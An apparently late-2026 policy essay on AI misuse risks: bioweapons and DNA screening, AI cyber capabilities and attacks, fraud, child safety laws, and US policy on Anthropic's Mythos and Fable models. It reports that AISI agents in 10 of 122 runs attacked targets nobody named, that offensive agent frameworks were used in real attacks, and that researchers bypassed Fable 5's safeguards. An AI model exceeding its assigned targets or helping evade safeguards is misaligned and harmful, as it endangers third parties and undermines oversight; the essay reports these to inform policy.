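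These safeguards inconvenience legitimate users. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that the public version of Anthropic's model switches users to a weaker one for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. The safeguards also work only while a company controls its model, because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing.

Governments have AI testing teams at UK AISI and CAISI, but the most developed public measure against biological misuse is screening DNA orders. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens checks both the customer and the requested sequence before filling an order. This makes misuse harder whether the customer took advice from a chatbot or a textbook, so screening is worth having even if the sceptics are right that AI provides little uplift.

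Screening has unusually broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes backing from both American parties and industry, and parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. But progress in the United States has been slow. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an order under President Biden that made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, which left their future uncertain.

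The replacement DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it. Those who violate the policy can lose that funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories and that a later administration could revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market, and NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in an open letter published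 by GEN.

Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) mostly welcomed the new policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins regards screening as one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, must now write the screening standards and test the suppliers. Endy doubts that funding for this work is assured.

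## Cyberattacks and fraud: harms that can be counted

Cyberattacks and fraud happen every day, so regulators can measure the harm from records, whereas they have to infer the danger of biological weapons from laboratory trials. Victims file police reports and insurance claims, computers keep logs, and banks record how much money left which account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. If attacks were independent of one another, chance alone would rarely move a yearly total of 89 by more than about 20, so something had probably changed. Regulators can't make this kind of comparison for AI-assisted pandemics, because there haven't been any.

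But the count doesn't show why the total rose. The 204 attacks were of every kind, and better reporting or one very active criminal gang could also raise the number. An advocate who uses such figures to argue for regulating AI has to show that AI caused the additional attacks, and ideally that rules for AI developers would have prevented them.

It also matters whether a person or the AI chose the victim. A person may ask a chatbot to write a deceptive email, or may give an AI agent a target and leave it to find a way in. Researchers call the second kind of attack autonomous because nobody guides the individual steps, but it is still misuse because a person chose the target. In 10 of 122 runs of one test by Britain's AISI, agents attacked someone nobody had told them to attack, which is a small loss of control. The rest of the evidence from 2026 is mostly about misuse.

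### What the British test networks show

AISI runs the most informative public tests. In the simpler ones, a model has to break into a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harder ones, called cyber ranges, are simulated company networks where a model must carry out every step of an attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed a range, in April 2026. That range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

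| Reported in 2026 | Model | Test network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
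| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck, because each version had only ten attempts. Its success on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before. Both versions had the same name, so a regulator who tested only newly named models could have missed the change.

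The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had built weaknesses into the network and started Mythos Preview inside it. There were no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run, the one in the headline, cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in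 all twelve attempts, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the unusual conditions behind that figure. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the model would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The task was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and the network was smaller than most, with fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

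AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, or develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems. The evidence from real products is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

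AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, but the tasks were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

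Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may matter more to criminals because their safeguards are easy to remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

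That month, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, before anyone could download it (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, downloadable models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its July results don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

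### Attacks on real organisations

The clearest official account of AI in real attacks came from the NCSC on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked since September with "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers wrote this software so that AI models could probe their clients' systems. Attackers now combine it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, explains that some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that people or agents could use later. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

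Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less sure. They pointed to a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two accounts may be compatible, because the NCSC's November account concerned attacks on long-known weaknesses. Attackers may have automated their existing methods before they made much use of newly discovered flaws.

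The NCSC attributes these attacks to people using AI but describes the increase only as "a marked rise". Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not they involved AI, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Like the NCSC's statement, the warning links the attacks to AI but doesn't show how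 common they are.

Better counting may not solve the problem, because AI usually leaves no trace in the data that security companies collect. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which investigators could prove that attackers had used AI, because the attackers left their development tools on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos, which sells security products, infers that AI-assisted attacks are more common than anyone can document. That is plausible, but the lack of evidence also lets people attribute any fast attack to AI. For example, attackers exploited a flaw in one company's software within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of how to do it. That speed is consistent with AI use, but skilled people could also have done it without AI.

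### How much ordinary security would help

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly says that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. The simplest response would therefore be for governments to pay for better security in hospitals and local councils, make software companies fix flaws faster, and require multi-factor authentication, all of which they could do without knowing which model an attacker had used.

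AI can increase the damage from familiar attacks by making them cheaper. Suppose a criminal has $10,000, each attempt costs $1,000, and 2% of attempts succeed. The criminal can make ten attempts and expects 0.2 successes. If AI cuts the cost to $50 per attempt, the same budget pays for 200 attempts and an expected four successes, with no improvement in technique. But if the targets used ordinary security measures to lower the success rate to 0.1%, the expected number of successes would fall back to 0.2.

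Most organisations won't improve that much. The NCSC has given the same basic advice many times, and many organisations still don't follow it. Operators of power stations and factories often can't update their control systems within three days, so Ampyx Cyber advises them to concentrate on keeping those systems off the internet.

Zero Energy also raises doubts about whether good practice will remain enough. Its designers followed much of the standard advice and the models still got in, although nobody was defending the network and the models had a head start. The NCSC's November assessment covered attacks that criminals had already carried out, often with cheap open models, while the December test examined the strongest models available. A week after saying that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands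 a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

Rules for frontier developers would mainly give defenders more time. An analysis in Lawfare agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody can now confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users, because downloadable models are already useful for attacks. This is a strong objection to relying on safeguards alone, but safeguards on the best closed models can still keep the newest capabilities from most criminals for a few months while defenders use those models to find and fix flaws. OpenAI, for instance, gives a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users. A regulator could require such arrangements and make companies act against illegal resellers. The benefit would depend on whether defenders used the time, so the evidence on cyberattacks supports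 ordinary security policy at least as much as frontier regulation.

### Fraud and the regulators who deal with it

Losses from fraud are even easier to measure. In its *Internet Crime Report* for 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses reported by victims, compared with $16.6 billion in 2024. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $893 million, or about 4% of the total. This figure depends on what victims noticed, since some won't have realised that a voice was synthetic, and others may have blamed AI for an ordinary trick.

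The best-known case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. That January, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls were meant to mislead voters, not to steal money, but they led the Federal Communications Commission to rule within weeks that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a telephone company that had carried them agreed to pay $1 million. Neither penalty applied to the company whose software had imitated the voice.

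Governments typically deal with fraud this way. Deceiving someone for money is already a crime, whatever tools the fraudster uses. The maker of a voice-cloning tool often can't tell a scam from a legitimate recording, because the words may be as innocent as "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone", and it doesn't see the phone call or the payment that follows. A bank sees the payment and can delay it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, allows the government to impose duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms.

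Rules for frontier models would also miss much of the technology used in fraud. Small, specialised programs can clone a voice, and a modest language model can write a convincing scam message. If regulators worried less about bioweapons and more about fraud, as some sceptics want, most of the work would therefore fall to banking and consumer regulators, who don't need to know how to test a frontier model.

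American regulators have tried, with little success, to hold companies responsible for how others use their AI tools. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed making a company liable if it supplied a tool that it knew, or had reason to know, others were using to impersonate people. The same year it banned Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake customer reviews, from selling that service. The commission withdrew the order in December 2025, after deciding that its complaint had not established a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

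## Child safety: broad support and a different set of regulators

As with fraud, existing laws and regulators already cover much of the harm that AI does to children, but child safety has far more political support. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to minors, had 76 co-sponsors in the 100-member Senate by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). By one advocate's count, only about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. The same advocate reports that governments at the latest G7 gave child safety the highest priority among AI risks. The ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but left out loss of control.

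Politicians can support child safety without accepting any forecast about AI. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes parents holding up pictures of their dead children while senators debated. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had told a rally of bereaved parents in May, "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids" (The Washington Times, 2026).

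Child-safety rules are also compatible with an AI race, because they restrict products for minors and leave companies free to develop more capable models. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump described a race for supremacy in AI and blamed state laws for slowing American companies. Section 8 directs officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, but not state child-safety protections. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework would similarly stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce "generally applicable" child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Biometric Update.

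The child safety exception in Section 8 limits only what officials propose to Congress. Other parts of the order create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and let agencies withhold some federal money, and neither provision has an exception for child safety. A law written specifically for AI companions also might not count as generally applicable.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and age checks

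Companies design companion chatbots to act as friends, partners or confidants. The most serious fear is that one will encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let her argue that the app was a defective product and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle this and similar lawsuits, according to Legis1, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

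OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The figure covers all ages, and many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot. The estimate is a good reason to require safe responses, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT made things worse or better.

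New York and California both require operators of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar suicide provision and adds protections against sexually explicit content for users whom the operator knows to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must tell the state how often they referred users to crisis services. Support for these rules had limits even in California. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

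Congress is considering its own rules. The CHATBOT Act, one of four bills the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 5 August, would require parental consent for minors' accounts. Companies would have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and tell any parent whose account was linked to the child's. Liu reports that another of the bills would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies could keep memories of children's conversations. On AI toys, the committee approved only a study and a plan for federal agencies.

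The law on sexual deepfakes is further along. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Cruz championed, made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise platforms that don't.

The evidence here is more direct, because making or sharing the image is itself the harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026. Other figures in the debate are less relevant. For example, Legis1 supports the case for the August bills with a survey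 by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which nearly 27% of minors reported an online sexual interaction in 2025, but that figure covers far more than AI.

Most of these protections depend on companies knowing which users are children. Methods of finding out, known as age assurance, range from checking a passport to estimating age from a face. Texas requires app stores to verify ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law while challenges continue, but did not rule on whether it was constitutional. Free-speech groups object that adults also have to prove their age. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that even a bill without an explicit age-check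 requirement would push companies to collect identity documents or facial scans to avoid liability.

### Lawyers and model testers

Lawyers do most of the work of enforcing these laws. State attorneys general and the FTC investigate companies for deceiving or endangering consumers. Families bring product-liability cases, in which a court decides whether a safer design would have prevented an injury. Officials can collect much of the evidence from products already on sale. An investigator can open an ordinary account, pose as a 13-year-old and save the replies, and a bereaved family may already have the chat logs.

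Frontier oversight needs different staff and powers from child safety regulation. A test like AISI's Zero Energy can take months to build. Testers also need secure access to models and enough information about unreleased systems to know what to look for. Teenagers can't use an unreleased model, so officials enforcing laws designed to protect them have little reason to inspect one.

Lawyers suing a company can obtain internal emails and research that reveal what it knew about a danger and when. Model testers often lack this power. Social media companies recently lost cases over harm to children in New Mexico and California. The FTC used its power to demand documents when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots in 2025, and has since opened an inquiry into safety incidents at AI developers. But lawsuits usually start after someone has been hurt, and can take years.

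Florida is trying to use consumer protection more broadly. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe while exposing minors to harmful material about eating disorders, self-harm and violence. OpenAI said its protections for young users lead the industry, and it moved the case to federal court. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September the state was also seeking to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge granted that request, consumer-protection lawyers would gain influence over frontier development, but model testers would still be needed to determine whether the guardrails worked.

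### An ally or a bargaining chip

Optimists hope that child-safety laws will make regulating AI companies a habit, and that parents who worry about chatbots will later support rules to prevent catastrophes. Pessimists fear that these laws will use up Congress's limited time. They also expect politicians to trade child-safety laws for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which could eliminate state rules on frontier AI.

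The optimists' best example is a fight in the summer of 2025 over a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, persuaded Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, Axios (2025) reported. But the exemption would not protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) said this made the exemption meaningless, and Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, also opposed the deal. Blackburn withdrew her support after 130 organisations raised the problem in a letter, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law.

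Child-safety groups had helped keep frontier regulation possible, but largely by accident. Blackburn had accepted the moratorium when she thought it would spare laws protecting children. When she withdrew her support, she said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed laws such as KOSA, which implied she might agree to preemption if those laws passed.

A year later the White House tried to make that trade. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that officials were negotiating with Blackburn to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting KOSA, age verification and protections against deepfakes. Her office said the package would not displace every state law on AI or child safety. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, describes meetings at which officials sounded out conservative advocacy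 groups and, separately, companies that reportedly included Apple, Google, Meta and xAI. The campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, says Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA after news of the package. Fight for the Future opposes KOSA, but if it is right about the timing, Meta was apparently willing to accept a law it had resisted in order to get preemption.

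Some people who wanted preemption also opposed the trade. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warned that pairing the issues could sabotage the debate on each. The James Madison Institute called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because of the harm to free speech. Trump met Cruz and Blackburn on 20 July but did not endorse the package (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). The next day Cruz said he expected to support it if Blackburn introduced it (NAMIC, 2026). By the autumn the deal was still not complete.

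In the House, negotiators had moved away from preemption. The KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures that includes parental controls for chatbots, left committee in March with only Republican votes. To pass it quickly, House leaders needed a two-thirds majority, which required Democratic votes. The compromise let states enact stricter child-safety laws, and the bill passed 267 to 117 in June. That concession did not protect state laws on frontier AI.

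A smaller trade did go through in July. The White House arranged for Meta and Google to send lower-ranking executives to a Senate hearing on child safety instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a bill on sentences for sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail. Senators had named the bill after a teenager, James Woods, and Lau and colleagues report that his parents condemned the deal.

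The pessimists' claim about legislative time has mixed support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on frontier AI before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety. On 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. But the committee then approved its four child-safety bills by voice vote in a single session, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Another reason for the delay was that senators still disagreed about mandatory testing and government oversight, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly, a lobbying firm's newsletter.

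Later events suggest that this disagreement mattered more. Eight weeks after the child-safety bills left committee, the frontier talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. Child safety gave Cruz a respectable reason to postpone a difficult session, but the frontier bill would probably have stalled anyway.

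Some states have legislated on both child safety and frontier AI. California enacted SB 243, its companion chatbot law, two weeks after SB 53, its frontier AI law, and New York also has a law on each. In Congress, too, the same legislators sometimes take up both issues. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in October 2025, a month after their bill on superintelligence. This shows that legislators can care about both, though here the interest in children did not come first.

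KOSA shows that broad support does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, as part of a larger package, but it did not get through the House. In mid-November 2026, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections at the start of that month, including 56 Senate seats. They will have less reason to accept preemption in return for child-safety laws, but they will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature.

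## Which concrete risks also advertise strategic advantage

Harm to children, fraud, biological weapons and cyberattacks are all concrete risks, but a defence ministry would draw different conclusions from a warning about each. Anyone who hopes to regulate AI without advertising its military value therefore has to choose carefully which risks to emphasise. A warning is most likely to make a military want AI when its forces could use the same capability against an enemy or would need the most advanced models to protect themselves.

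A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is a faulty product with no military appeal. An official could conceivably wonder whether a system that holds a child's attention for hours could also spread propaganda, but bereaved parents don't describe the harm that way when they lobby Congress. The usual remedies, such as age checks and referrals to crisis services, don't require a better model either.

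Fraud is slightly more useful to a state. A spy could impersonate an enemy officer with the kind of deepfake that deceived an Arup employee in Hong Kong. But fraud doesn't require the best models, so a country gains little here from having them.

Biological weapons sound much more military, but warning that AI could help people make them does little to advertise AI as a strategic advantage. A contagious pathogen can spread back to the attacker's own population, and most states have renounced such weapons by treaty. Officials who hear the warning mainly learn who should not have access to the models. The warning could still contribute to a race. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty, so a government might suspect a rival of doing the same with AI's help and begin defensive research that looks offensive from outside. But some of the best protections,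 including DNA screening, don't require a frontier model.

A model that can break into well-protected networks is useful for both attack and defense, because both start with finding flaws in software. Whoever has the better model first can fix their own systems and break into other people's before the owners catch up. Intelligence agencies already do this work in peacetime. AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168. A regulator could treat that figure as a warning, while an intelligence officer could use it to estimate what a break-in would cost.

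Child safety advertises strategic advantage the least, but it mostly creates work for consumer-protection lawyers. The risk of cyberattacks creates demand for the technical testers that frontier oversight needs, but also gives governments a good reason to want the best models for themselves. Bioweapons may be the best compromise for advocates, since testing for them also requires experts with access to frontier models, though the evidence that AI helps people build them is more disputed.

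An advocate of slowing AI has a broader objection to arguments from misuse, which is that they lead back to the competition frame. If the danger is that bad people will have powerful AI, an obvious answer is that good people need even more powerful AI. That answer is strong for cyberattacks, because defenders benefit from finding flaws first, but much weaker for loss of control, because a system its developers can't control may not help the side that built it.

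### Mythos and the American government

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. According to the company, as quoted by the think tank CSIS in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. Because the stated danger was hacking, officials in Washington could take it seriously without believing anything about AGI.

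*Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Parts of the government also wanted to use the model. Since February the Pentagon had been trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk", after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. But by 19 April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws, but Axios could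 not establish how the NSA was using the model. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency and that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. TechSpot's article on that report said it was still unclear whether the model had played any part in active campaigns.

Even if the NSA used Mythos Preview only for defence, the military had begun relying on it while arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. A warning about chatbots and children would be very unlikely to lead the military to rely on an AI model.

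### The order Trump cancelled

Some officials also wanted rules. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS reports that technology companies and other parts of the White House objected. The resulting draft order relied on companies voluntarily giving the government up to 90 days of early access to their most powerful models. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory.

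The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May, then called it off about three hours before, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Another reason may have been that several chief executives could not attend, according to some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

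An argument about the race with China therefore helped stop an order about cybersecurity. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Although the order was framed around hacking, its opponents still associated it with larger fears.

Still, the administration had already used the China argument against state AI laws months before the warning about Mythos. Two days before the cancellation, Vice President JD Vance said the president wanted America to "win the AI race". Opponents would probably have raised China against any rule that might delay powerful models, whichever harm it addressed.

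### The order he signed

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, but the maximum period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a company can voluntarily let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that some news reports mistook this for 30 days before public release. The partners might have the model to themselves for much longer, so officials who help choose them could gain lasting influence over the market.

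The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered. The benchmark assesses cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangers were helping people make bioweapons or deceiving its developers would not qualify. The most capable models may have all of these abilities, but the order doesn't require officials to look for the other two.

Much of the order promotes the use of AI. It directs officials to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Prosecutors are to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory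 licensing or approval before release.

Jones Walker interprets the cut from 90 days to 30 as evidence that officials saw early access more as a burden on competitiveness than as a safeguard. Limited staff could also explain the cut. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have been examining about six models at a time if they spent 90 days on each, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

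Three days after signing the order, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and directs agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had 90 days to plan for more computing power and 120 days to speed up their purchasing. They must also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and develop standard methods for testing it.

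The memorandum does not mention Mythos, and the administration had wanted faster military adoption for some time. One clause requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The cyber warning was therefore one of several influences on policy that week.

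### From voluntary review to direct restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newest model with strong safeguards, and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either version. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off access for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

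Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that several less capable models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

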